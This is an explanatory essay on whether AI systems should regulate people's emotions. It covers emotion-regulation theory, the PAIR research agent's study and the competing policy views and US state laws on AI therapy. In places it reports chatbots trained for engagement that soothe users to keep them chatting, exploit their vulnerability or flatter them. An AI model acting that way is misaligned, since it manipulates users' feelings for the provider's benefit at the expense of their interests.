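# Should AI Systems Be Permitted to Regulate the Emotional States of the People They Serve?

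## What it means for an AI system to regulate a person's emotions

Emotion regulation is any attempt to change which emotions a person has, how strong they are or how long they last. People regulate their own emotions, for example by counting to ten before answering an email, and each other's, as when a parent soothes a child after a nightmare. Some AI systems now do this too, by estimating how a user feels and then choosing words, a tone of voice or music meant to change that feeling.

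Many people already take their feelings to chatbots, so the question is practical. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of US adults who use the internet turned to chatbots for personal, emotional or social matters. Half of that group said the conversations make them feel better when they are stressed or upset, according to *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on the same survey. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) covers a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. But more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they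 help, according to the Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026).

The systems vary widely. Therapy chatbots such as Wysa offer exercises drawn from psychotherapy, and companion chatbots such as Replika act as a friend or partner. Companies sell general-purpose assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) for other work, but users confide in them too. *Emotional AI as affective artifacts* (Ho and Ho, 2024) adds less obvious examples: the recommendation algorithms behind YouTube and TikTok, Spotify playlists fitted to a listener's mood, software that reads callers' voices for call-centre staff, emotion trackers in workplaces and schools, and toy robots that react to a child's face. The systems also include research agents. Few people use them, but their designers publish how they work, which companies seldom do.

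### Emotions, and five places to change them

The psychologist James Gross supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing emotion regulation. In *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002), an emotion arises when something important to a person is at stake, and it changes the person's behaviour, experience and body. Regulation is possible because an emotion makes some actions more likely without forcing any of them. A frightened person, for example, may run but doesn't have to.

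A mood lasts longer than an emotion and has no particular object. Someone who is angry is angry at a landlord, for example, but a person can feel low all Sunday without feeling low about anything. The boundary is loose, and researchers commonly describe both by their valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is, and their arousal, which is how activated the person is. Anxiety and dejection are both unpleasant, but arousal is high in anxiety and low in dejection. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, with high arousal in excitement and low arousal in calm. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, which is how much in control the person feels.

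Emotion regulation includes more than cheering someone up. Gross counts raising, maintaining or lowering any emotion, positive or negative, even when people do it without noticing. He does not call regulation good or bad in itself, because the techniques that let a surgeon operate may also let a torturer carry on.

The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* calls regulation "intrinsic" when people work on their own emotions and "extrinsic" when they work on someone else's, and McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, include both in their definition. An AI system that chooses its response to change a user's feelings is an extrinsic regulator. But a user who opens an app to calm down is also regulating her own emotions, with the app as her tool. Both descriptions can be true of the same conversation, and much of the disagreement about whether to permit AI regulation of emotions depends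 on which description a person finds more natural.

There are endless ways to change an emotion. Gross's process model sorts them into five families according to when they step in. He explains most of them through a student with a big exam the next day:

- Situation selection means approaching or avoiding a situation for the sake of how it will feel. The student has dinner with a friend who always makes her laugh, and skips the last-minute study session full of nervous classmates.
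- Situation modification changes a situation she is already in. The friend asks whether she is ready, and she makes it clear that she would rather talk about something else.
- Attentional deployment leaves the situation alone and moves her attention within it. The talk turns upsetting anyway, so she counts the ceiling tiles.
- Cognitive change alters what the thing means to her. She reminds herself that it's only a test and doesn't measure her worth as a human being.
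- Response modulation comes last, once the emotion is under way. She fails miserably and hides her embarrassment. Slow breathing also belongs here, and so do drugs for anxiety.

The timing of regulation affects its results. Gross showed people a short film of an arm amputation. He asked one group to think about it so that they would feel nothing (reappraisal, a form of cognitive change), asked another to hide their reactions (suppression, a form of response modulation), and let the rest simply watch. Both instructions reduced visible disgust, but only reappraisal reduced the feeling itself. The people who suppressed felt as disgusted as those who just watched, and their bodies showed more signs of stress. An AI system that judges its success by how calm a person looks on camera would therefore count suppression as a success.

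### The loop

A regulating system senses something about the person, infers a state from it, chooses a target state, acts, and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop, and a thermostat is a familiar example.

Ho and Ho list facial expressions, heartbeat, breathing, gait, sweat, word choice and tone of voice among the signals that commercial products collect. Collecting these signals is easier than inferring emotions from them, because the same signal can accompany different feelings. *Affective Computing*, an older committee document from the engineers' association IEEE, warned that facial expressions may not be universal, so a system trained on one culture could misread people from another.

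The next step is to set a target, the emotional state that the system tries to bring about. The people who live in a house set their own thermostat, but a designer can choose an emotional target for users without much thought. Most of the ethical questions concern this choice. The system then acts, usually by talking, though it can also change a voice, a colour or a playlist. *ER-EDF* (2026), a proposal for speech systems that respond with empathy, takes a cycle that Gross devised for people managing their own emotions (decide whether regulation is needed, select a strategy, carry it out) and applies it to a machine acting on someone else. Under this proposal, the system should recognise the user's emotion and also decide explicitly how its reply will regulate it.

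A system can read emotions without regulating them in this sense. Aura, a system built at ETH Zürich (Schuchert and Holz, *Aura*, 2026), monitors a user's face and changes a language model's answer while the user is still taking it in. In a study of 20 people looking up information, participants felt they learned more with Aura than with a plain Llama-3 model, and interaction time was 21% shorter. Aura aims to help the user understand, and confusion clearing from the user's face is a sign that the explanation worked.

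### One session with PAIR

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that carries out all five steps. PAIR, short for Perceptual Affective Inference and Regulation, is a web app with an animated avatar, and it uses commercial language models for reasoning.

Suppose a student opens PAIR shortly before an exam, when it is too late to prepare further. She types or speaks a few sentences about what is going on. If she speaks, her browser turns the speech into text and PAIR uses only the text, so it cannot detect a shaking voice.

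A small model first sorts her account. If the account describes a single event, it goes to a prompt based on appraisal theory, the idea that emotions follow from how people judge their circumstances. This prompt has Claude Opus 4.8 work through what the situation means to her, what she wanted and expected, how events differed from that, and how well she can cope, then infer her emotional state. Accounts with several interacting parts, such as a quarrel after a bad night's sleep, go to a longer prompt that also considers the body. The researchers picked these two prompts in a blind tournament on 30 real events from their own lives or those of people close to them. Simply asking the model for the emotion came last in 53 of 90 rankings.

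The model estimates the person's valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 9. It also labels her emotions and estimates how intense the feeling is, how much she can control the situation, and whether the event is in the past or the future. While the model runs, she rates herself on the same three scales without seeing its estimate, so it can't influence her ratings.

Intensity and control then point to a strategy:

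| | She can control the situation | She can't |
|---|---|---|
| Mild feeling | Situation modification | Cognitive change |
| Intense feeling | Attentional deployment | Response modulation |

These are starting points, and the timing of the event can override them. Situation selection is missing because the user has already chosen the event to talk about. Our student is very anxious and can't move the exam, which suggests response modulation. One real participant who got this kind of advice before an exam drank warm water, breathed deeply, and said it worked.

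PAIR writes a plan and carries it out over about ten turns, asking about the situation and acknowledging the feeling before suggesting a first step. It also adjusts its delivery to the target state. It changes the pace and energy of its synthetic voice and the colour of the background, and it slows the avatar's pulse if the aim is to calm her down.

Afterwards the model rereads her original account, its own first estimate and the whole conversation, and estimates her state again. She also rates herself again. The model's second estimate doesn't trigger more guidance. Each evening, PAIR summarizes the day in a note of at most 150 words, covering recurring themes, errors in its estimates, the user's corrections and which suggestions helped. Later sessions draw on this note, so PAIR uses feedback to adjust its guidance mostly from one day to the next.

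In this procedure, PAIR never asks the student how she would like to feel. It works out a target from its reading of her state and its designers' theory of what helps. Hardly anyone would object to this for exam nerves. But a participant in the study complained that solutions could feel overwhelming when "sometimes you just want something to listen to you", and a better reading of her emotions would not have fixed that. In a longer paper on the same deployment, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) recommend that such systems find out whether the user wants to keep talking or get practical help, and check that she is ready before offering advice.

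### Fourteen days with 19 people

The researchers recruited 24 adults in the United States, of whom 19 finished. They were 18 to 33 years old, mostly comfortable with AI and not in psychological or psychiatric treatment, and they earned up to $80. Over 14 days they completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each, with a median length of under three minutes.

PAIR read valence fairly well. Its first estimates correlated with people's own ratings at r = .68 (.67 in the longer paper), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and missed by 1.2 points on average. For arousal, the correlation was .24. The estimates therefore accounted for about 46% of the variation in people's valence ratings and under 6% of the variation in their arousal ratings. When the researchers reduced the task to classifying arousal as low or high, PAIR was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Eight of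 the 19 people said PAIR had, in some cases, identified the right kind of feeling but at the wrong strength. One of them was "just trying to vent" and wasn't actually mad.

That weakness matters because the choice of strategy depends partly on the emotion's intensity. The loss of tone of voice may well be the cause. A system that kept the audio might do better, but it would collect more intimate data.

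Most of the accuracy in estimating valence, or how good or bad a person feels, came from the underlying model. Claude Opus 4.8 without the appraisal prompt reached r = .64, compared with .32 for a method that averages emotion scores for individual words. If this result holds more widely, a general-purpose assistant built on a similar model can already roughly estimate its user's valence, even if no one designed it to.

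PAIR's estimates of arousal were 0.13 points too low on average before the conversations and 1.1 points too low afterward. The estimates imply that users became calmer by about 0.6 points, but users' own arousal ratings rose by 0.33. PAIR also underestimated the improvement in valence, though by less. Its estimates implied a gain of about 0.2 points, while people reported about half a point. A loop that relied on its own readings and never asked the user would therefore be acting on inaccurate estimates, at least for arousal.

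Users also might not notice such errors. They rated PAIR's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and those ratings had almost no relation to how far off its estimates were. This is partly to be expected, because users never saw the estimates and nearly all their ratings were near the top of the scale. Quan and colleagues attribute the sense of being understood to PAIR's asking questions and acknowledging the feeling before giving advice. Sessions went worse when people felt misread. Among the 12 participants who corrected PAIR in some sessions but not others, valence fell by 0.27 points in the sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 in the others.

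People reported feeling better. Their valence ratings rose by 0.53 points on the 9-point scale across all sessions, and by 1.34 in sessions that began low (4 or below). Ratings barely changed in sessions that began high (7 or above), at −0.11. Arousal fell by 0.55 when people began anxious and rose by 0.78 when they began dejected, which is what a sensible regulator of emotions would aim for.

Roughly the same pattern would also appear if PAIR did very little, and the study had no control group. People who report an extreme feeling tend to report a less extreme one next time, whatever happens in between. This regression to the mean would raise low scores and calm anxious ones. It can't easily explain the whole result, because it should lower high scores about as much as it raises low ones, and here the gains at the bottom were far larger than the losses at the top. Something probably did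 raise the average, but it could have been the act of putting a problem into words (one participant said that writing it down made it feel smaller) or the wish to give a friendly avatar a good mark. Quan and colleagues recommend that future studies include unguided journaling as a comparison. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 0.53 came from the guidance. Trials of therapy chatbots do have comparison groups, though they mostly measure symptoms over weeks.

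The choice of strategy made no detectable difference either. Average gains ranged from 0.37 points for attentional deployment to 0.67 for situation modification, a spread that chance could easily produce (p = .90). PAIR may have matched strategies to situations so well that all four worked about equally well, or the strategy may hardly matter and the benefit may come from three minutes of attentive questions. The data can't distinguish these explanations because PAIR chose each strategy according to the user's state rather than at random. The second explanation would matter more for policy, since any competent chatbot can ask attentive questions.

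### Whose target?

*Moodie* (2026) also makes it hard to limit the definition of emotional regulation to products designed for it. The study compared plain GPT-4o with a chatbot built for people troubled by the fear of missing out. After a week, that fear had declined in both groups, and both reported less self-blame and rumination, with no reliable difference between them. The study was small, and everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so it can't show that either chatbot caused the change.

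Every system that talks to people has some effect on how they feel. A clear explanation of a tax form brings relief, and a curt refusal annoys. This influence is incidental unless the system selects its behaviour to bring about a target emotional state, in which case it is regulation. Nobody has to specify that target explicitly. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) points out that developers often train AI systems to maximise engagement, which leads the systems to serve people what they already agree with or enjoy. It also acknowledges that a system which mirrors a user's feelings may inadvertently exploit that user's vulnerability. If training favours replies that leave people soothed and chatting, the finished system will tend to soothe people and keep them chatting, although no engineer specified a mood. That effect does not seem incidental, even though the target is implicit.

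It helps to ask who chose the emotional state the system aims for. A woman who is furious because her employer dismissed her unfairly might talk to a chatbot every night. She may want to stay angry long enough to write a good appeal. A clinician treating her for insomnia may want her calm by eleven o'clock. The company that runs the chatbot earns more if she comes back tomorrow, so it may benefit most if she feels that only the chatbot understands her. The chatbot could give the same gentle first reply whichever of these states it aimed for, but its later replies would differ when she wanted to stop talking or when the helpful thing to tell her was unwelcome.

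Targets set by well-intentioned designers are harder to classify. *Significant Other AI* (2025) proposes a long-term companion with a module that predicts the user's emotional course and selects validation, reframing or gentle challenge to promote "long-term emotional homeostasis". The designers chose that goal, though it sounds benign and many users might agree to it. PAIR's target was also chosen by its developers, who had nothing to sell. For the question of permission, such targets belong with the provider's, because the user did not choose them and usually does not know what they are. A clinician's target at least comes with a diagnosis, a duty of care and someone to complain to.

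There are four competing views on whether AI systems should be permitted to regulate people's emotions. Some people think adults should be free to seek emotional support from any AI they like, and that others should interfere only to stop fraud or serious harm. A more cautious group would permit only treatments that have been properly tested and that professionals oversee. Others care less about evidence or credentials than about who sets the emotional goal, and would permit emotional regulation as long as the user does. A fourth group would ban certain kinds of emotional influence even if the user has agreed to them.

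## The view that adults may choose emotional support from AI freely

On this view, adults need no one's permission to tell an AI about a bad day. Most people who argue this attach conditions, which differ enough that it matters whose version of the view is being discussed.

### Who holds it

This view is persuasive largely because users say these systems help them. Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She lost him when large Chinese technology companies shut down companion services to comply with rules that took effect on 15 July 2026, and she cried for days. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said (Fortune, 2026). Phoebe Zhang, another Chinese user, talks to two AI boyfriends every day and turns to them after nightmares. Her friends say her happiness shows (The Star, *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem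 for Beijing*, 2026).

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) draws similar accounts from 11 Reddit forums, several of them devoted to companion chatbots. One person confided in a chatbot to avoid burdening friends. Another saw a psychologist but also relied on AI for help with anxiety, alcoholism and an abusive situation. The accounts also show risks, since the second person depends on the chatbot and hopes it never changes, and someone else expected to be alone again if access ended. People who tried a companion chatbot and were indifferent to it are also unlikely to post about it.

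Some therapists oppose bans too. Amy Sutton, a British therapist, blames the demand for AI companions on isolation, the loss of places such as pubs and youth clubs, and limited mental health services. In TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, she warns that "banning apps that provide relief from that may just push the issue elsewhere". But she also wants more regulation, and says companies design most AI tools to keep users coming back. Her profession is divided. TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* reported that therapists thought the Chinese restrictions were for the best.

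American policy groups make the fullest case, mostly in reply to new laws. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Illinois and Nevada had already banned AI therapy. The groups' positions run roughly from most to least permissive:

- Omary and Huddleston (2026), in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, write for the libertarian Cato Institute. They oppose the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would make everyone verify their age before using a chatbot and bar under-18s from companions.
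- Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute would keep AI therapy legal, with clear labels and rules aimed at likely harms. In The Star's *When AI therapy helps* (2025), Barkley describes using an AI therapist that helped in stressful moments when a human counsellor wasn't available.
- The R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* objects to the Illinois ban largely because it shuts out professionals. An unlicensed life coach may guide a client through a chatbot session there, but a licensed psychologist may not. This is an argument against one kind of ban, and it is compatible with a good deal of oversight.

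### The access argument

1. Many people in distress get no adequate treatment, or wait a long time for it.
2. A chatbot is available immediately and costs little or nothing.
3. For someone who would otherwise have no help, some support is better than none.
4. So the state should not take that support away.

Mental health care is in short supply in the United States. In 2025, 54.6 million adults had a mental illness and 50.9% of them received treatment, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the national survey. Almost 27 million went without treatment, including nearly 6 million with a serious mental illness. HRSA's *Behavioral Health Workforce Brief 2025* (2025) puts the average wait for behavioural health services at 48 days and cites a 2022 finding that six in ten psychologists don't accept new patients.

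People in poorer countries often have no mental health worker to wait for. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment in high-income countries, compared with 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Low-income countries have barely one mental health worker per 100,000 people, according to FORUT's *World mental health today*, a summary of World Health Organization data.

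In England the wait depends heavily on the condition. In the three months to April 2026, 189,509 adults with serious mental illness were still waiting for a second contact with community services, and the median wait since referral was 66 days, according to the NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). Talking therapy for anxiety and depression usually starts sooner. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors* (2026) reports that 85.2% of people who finished a course in June 2026 had started within six weeks, but that figure leaves out anyone who gave up.

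Not everyone who goes without mental health treatment wants it. Of the 29.5 million American adults with an untreated mental illness in 2024, only 21%, or about 6 million, felt an unmet need for treatment, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie*. However, the most common reason for going without treatment in SAMHSA's 2025 list was the belief that people should be able to handle their problems on their own (72.9%), ahead of cost (61.4%) and lack of time (48.3%). People who want to handle problems on their own might use an app even if they would never call a clinic.

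But a shortage of therapists is not evidence that chatbots work. The need is also large among people for whom chatbots seem least suitable. FORUT reports that 71% of people with psychosis receive no mental health services. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* also includes the objection that studies showing chatbots reduce loneliness measure the wrong thing. Human therapists try to build a capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, not necessarily to send patients home happier. The money now going into technology could train many more therapists.

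Omary and Huddleston offer two pieces of evidence that chatbots do meet the need. In a survey of over 1,000 adolescents and young adults, 13% had used a chatbot for mental health support, and more than 90% of those found it helpful. In a study of over 1,000 Replika users, 30 volunteered that the chatbot had saved them from suicide. Those 30 reports should be taken seriously, but the study can't show what would have happened to these users without Replika, or how people who had stopped using it fared. Omary and Huddleston call the belief that restricting minors' access would prevent suicides "closer to a hypothesis than a finding". Their own suggestion that there may be dozens of unseen good outcomes for every bad one is no better supported.

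Defenders can reply that a chatbot only has to help more than having nobody, even if it helps less than a therapist, and that an adult can close the app if it doesn't help. The trial by Kuta and colleagues lends the first point some support, since depression scores on one scale fell further among people assigned to talk to ChatGPT than among people who received nothing.

The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Free the People's *Why We Should Let AI Compete in Mental Health Care* asks whether shutting down experiments makes a failing system safer or merely more stagnant. Shutting down a breathing exercise would clearly add little safety, because a useless one wastes only ten minutes of the user's time. The question is harder when a soothing product might delay care that someone needs, because feeling soothed could be what stops her from noticing that she needs it.

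### The liberty argument

1. Adults may manage their moods with music, friends, alcohol and self-help books, without a licence and without proving that any of it works.
2. Talking to a chatbot is another way of managing one's mood, and no more dangerous than some of these.
3. The state should treat similar choices alike.
4. So adults should be free to talk to chatbots about their feelings.

Alcohol is the most useful comparison because it is plainly risky. SAMHSA reports that 129.1 million Americans aged 12 or older drank in the past month, and 25.7 million had an alcohol use disorder in the past year. Adults still do not need a prescription to drink a glass of wine after a bad day, so it would be odd to require one for a conversation with an AI.

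Restrictions also affect more products and people than their supporters may intend. The Illinois law covers any AI service meant to "improve mental health", which could include meditation and journaling apps, as Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute points out in a report carried by the US television station KVIA. Age checks meant for children also apply to adults. Omary and Huddleston object that the GUARD Act would require every adult to upload an ID or undergo a biometric scan just to ask a chatbot a question.

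The obvious objection is that a chatbot, unlike a song, can respond to each thing a user reveals, and the company behind it may profit when she returns. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that the market can't fix this, because a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to rivals that don't. General-purpose assistants may face the same pressure. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that OpenAI's January 2026 decision to introduce advertising on ChatGPT brings in the incentives that degraded social media.

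Chatbots are not alone in adapting to people's moods or profiting from repeat use. Friends adapt skillfully to each other's moods, and a private therapist earns more when a client books again. A streaming service does both when it fits a playlist to a listener's mood. But a therapist answers to a licensing board, and a friend has no sales target. A companion chatbot adapts to its user's mood and may profit from continued use, often without a licensing board to oversee it.

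The comparison with alcohol supports an adult's freedom to confide in a chatbot, but it doesn't settle how a company may design one. Adults don't need a licence to drink, but bars need one to sell alcohol and may not serve children, and brewers must follow rules too.

Defenders can reasonably reply that rules for sellers also affect buyers. Li broke no rule, but she still lost her companion. TechRadar reports that some Chinese companies disabled personality features rather than follow the new requirements. In the United States, some therapy apps blocked users in states with bans, according to Newsday, while many of the laws didn't cover generic chatbots such as ChatGPT. A ban may therefore move people from a product built for emotional support to one that wasn't. This is a strong reason to prefer rules that companies can realistically follow, but it doesn't show that there should be no rules.

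The UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued that governments should invest in public AI companions to relieve health services, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025). This would avoid the profit motive, since a public companion wouldn't need to sell subscriptions. But it would still adapt to its users, and many people who hold the liberty view would not be much happier to have the government adjust their mood instead of a company.

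### The unavoidability argument

1. Every reply has a tone, and every tone has some effect on the user's feelings.
2. So no assistant can be emotionally neutral.
3. If the influence will happen anyway, it is better for developers to consider it than to leave it to chance.
4. So developers should be free to shape it deliberately.

A standard crisis message with a hotline number also influences how the user feels, sometimes badly, though a cautious company might regard it as the neutral choice. One Reddit user in the study by Huang and colleagues had been crying to an AI character during a depressive moment, and found that the switch to generic crisis responses felt impersonal and made things worse. Omary and Huddleston add that clinicians have long known that an abrupt referral, made before there is any rapport, can deepen shame and stop people from talking.

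Influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every aim acceptable. A nurse's manner inevitably affects her patients, but she may not use it to steer frightened ones towards her brother's private clinic. The argument also conflates affective influence, which no assistant can avoid, with emotion regulation, which an assistant often can avoid.

Defenders can reply that the distinction between intended and incidental emotional influence is less clear than it looks. A developer who tests two tones, learns that one leaves users calmer and ships it has made a choice about their feelings. This is right, and it means developers can't escape responsibility by saying that they never set out to affect anyone's emotions. But that responsibility doesn't entitle them to influence emotions however they like. The argument defeats a blanket rule against affecting users' feelings, and leaves open which feelings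 a company may try to produce and for whose benefit.

### What its holders concede

Supporters of this view can most easily accept rules against fraud. Barkley admits that some AI therapy tools are oversold, and praises Utah for requiring disclaimers about what a tool is and is not. R Street also supports disclosure rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, Ambrose (2026) would require chatbots to disclose paid content and would set clear standards for licensed AI professional services. Yet Ambrose also warns policymakers not to "scapegoat" sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or good for them. These concessions therefore address false claims about a chatbot but not its flattery, which may matter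 more to someone who talks to it every night.

R Street wants companies to look for ways to connect users directly to emergency services when those users seem to be a serious threat to themselves or others. Omary and Huddleston fear that the GUARD Act's penalties of $100,000 per violation would lead companies to remove any discussion of suicide and leave only hotline numbers. They would rather reward companies that invest in detecting distress and give them a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The shield fits poorly with the rest of the view. If regulators don't check a product before people use it, lawsuits are one of the main remedies left when it hurts someone, and a shield would weaken that remedy.

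Nearly everyone who holds this view treats children differently from adults, but they disagree about how to protect them. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) opposes bans for minors, partly because the age checks would create privacy risks for adults. Ambrose proposes letting parents set a flag once on a child's device and requiring apps with age-restricted content to check it. Omary and Huddleston likewise want parents and other trusted adults to decide, not policymakers. But a voluntary flag protects only the children whose parents set it. Relying on parents also fits poorly with one of Omary and Huddleston's own examples of someone who needs a chatbot, a teenager who can't safely tell the family about wanting therapy.

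## The view that only tested treatments under professional oversight should be allowed

Supporters of this view regard an AI system intended to relieve someone's distress as therapy. They want it to meet the same standards as other therapy, with evidence that it works and a qualified person who is accountable when it goes wrong.

Most of the case for this view comes from professional bodies, which acknowledge that people need help. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists a shortage of providers and an insurance system that leaves many people without cover among the reasons millions turn to chatbots, but the association worries about the help they find there. Vaile Wright, one of its senior directors, explains in the Daily Herald that therapists validate their clients but must also notice unhealthy thinking and help them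 challenge it. Wright was commenting on a Stanford study in which researchers told chatbots that they had just lost a job, then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. Several chatbots simply listed bridges, missing the implied suicide risk, though newer models may well detect it.

Some regulators and patient groups agree. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses professionals, says in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* that residents deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs". Patient groups have asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, according to MedTech Dive. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a research review by Italian psychologists, argues that generative AI should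 remain an addition to human therapy, strictly supervised by clinicians.

Testing and supervision are separate demands, and a product can meet one without the other. The London company Limbic, for example, plans to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, with a clinician overseeing it. The FDA has admitted Limbic to a pilot programme that lets companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from patients. This arrangement could satisfy someone who cares mainly about supervision, but not someone who wants evidence before the product is sold.

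### The professional-duty argument

People in distress are badly placed to judge the emotional support they get, and harmful support can feel comforting, so they can't be relied on to leave a bad service as they would a bad restaurant. The PAIR study is some evidence for this, since its users felt understood whether or not the system had read them accurately.

Cavalera and colleagues write that therapists introduce "calibrated mismatches", deliberate departures from the client's own account that help the client see it as one perspective among several. A chatbot that mostly mirrors its user doesn't do this, and the user might not notice the difference. If the woman who is furious about her dismissal talked to a chatbot every night, it could agree each time that her employer behaved monstrously. A therapist might eventually ask why she still hasn't sent the appeal, but she could easily rate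 the chatbot higher.

The evidence for this harm is too weak to support the argument. Cavalera and colleagues suggest that chatbots may encourage compulsive use by activating the brain's reward circuits, but they rely on brain scans from research on social media and other digital platforms. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a chatbot to have more clinical sensitivity. One small trial in their review, with 60 participants, is evidence against the fear that comfort keeps people from seeking care. Within three months, 93% of those given a chatbot entered treatment, compared with 70% of the control group.

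The rest of the argument is that therapists have duties to their clients that do not apply to software by default. A therapist must be competent, keep what the client says confidential, refer the client elsewhere when a problem is beyond the therapist's skill, and accept liability for mistakes. Supporters of Maine's law stressed competence in testimony to the state legislature, arguing that the core tasks of therapy depend on a professional's training, experience and ethical judgment.

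A legislature could, however, impose most of these duties on companies without requiring a therapist. It could order them to keep conversations private, test their products, refer users in crisis and pay compensation for harm. Personal accountability is harder to impose on a company. A large company can pay a $10,000 fine out of revenue, while a therapist who loses a licence can no longer practise. A therapist who sees a client every week may also notice that the client has stopped eating, which the client might never mention to an app.

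The premise that relieving distress is therapy is open to a different objection, because priests and friends relieve distress too. Illinois exempts religious counselling and peer support from its ban, so even the strictest lawmakers don't apply the premise to people, and instead require a licence for clinical services. Cavalera and colleagues would similarly class fully automated chatbots as self-help tools rather than psychotherapy.

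### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Illinois and Nevada turned this view into law in 2025, while Utah required disclosure instead. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025).

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
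|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | July 2025 | May 2025 |
| Companies may not | Provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Offer AI "specifically programmed" to give professional mental health care, or imply that their AI can give it | Run a mental health chatbot without disclosing that it is AI, sell or share users' messages (with a few exceptions), or use those messages to target adverts |
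| Professionals may not | Let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions alone | Use AI in the direct care of patients | The chapter covers suppliers only |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation; professional discipline for licensed providers | $2,500 per violation |
| A general-purpose assistant may still | Probably comfort and advise users, if its company doesn't offer it as therapy | Do the same, if nobody built it for professional care or presents it that way | Do the same, and even hold therapy-like conversations if its company follows the rules above |

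The "probably" for Illinois reflects the act's broad wording about improving mental health, which could cover much of what assistants do. The act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, but it doesn't make clear whether something interactive, like a chatbot, qualifies.

Both bans are stricter in one respect than the view behind them. A psychologist in Chicago could not use PAIR with a client even while sitting beside them, because PAIR converses with users and infers their emotions. Neither act makes an exception for a product that has passed clinical trials. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. That objection carries weight if the goal is tested treatment, since the laws regulate who delivers therapy and contain little about whether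 it works.

Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" could also discourage companies from improving how their assistants respond to mental health problems. A company that worked with clinicians to make its assistant better at handling panic attacks might come closer to breaking the law than one that did nothing. But the act also orders the state to publish advice for people who use AI while seeking relief from a mental health condition, so its drafters evidently expected residents to keep using it this way.

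The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a condition. Avoiding the word "therapy" is therefore not enough to exempt a supplier. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks. Suppliers that keep a suitable safety policy gain a rebuttable legal presumption in their favour, which Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*, describes as a shield against claims that they practised therapy without a licence.

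### The laws of 2026, and who enforces them

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also passed restrictions in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), though the restrictions differ more than the headline suggests.

Vermont's law comes closest to the view as its supporters usually state it. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) allows companies to offer mental health services only through a mental health professional or an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools, including FDA-authorised software they have prescribed or recommended, if they first review and approve the services. The attorney general and private individuals can sue companies that break the rules. Maine's governor signed a law in April, according to the Maine Legislature's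 *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick, that law also has exceptions for approved research and for AI treatments that federal health authorities have authorised.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* mainly restricts what companies may claim about AI systems, although Becker's describes the law as a ban on therapy chatbots. Companies may not suggest that an AI system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's, or that conversations with it are as confidential as therapy. Professionals may let AI converse with clients only if they take part in the conversation in real time. Coaching, journaling and mood-monitoring tools are exempt if they disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care and don't diagnose or treat disorders. The exemption for FDA-authorised products carries the same conditions,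 so read literally, it would exclude a product that the FDA had authorised to treat depression.

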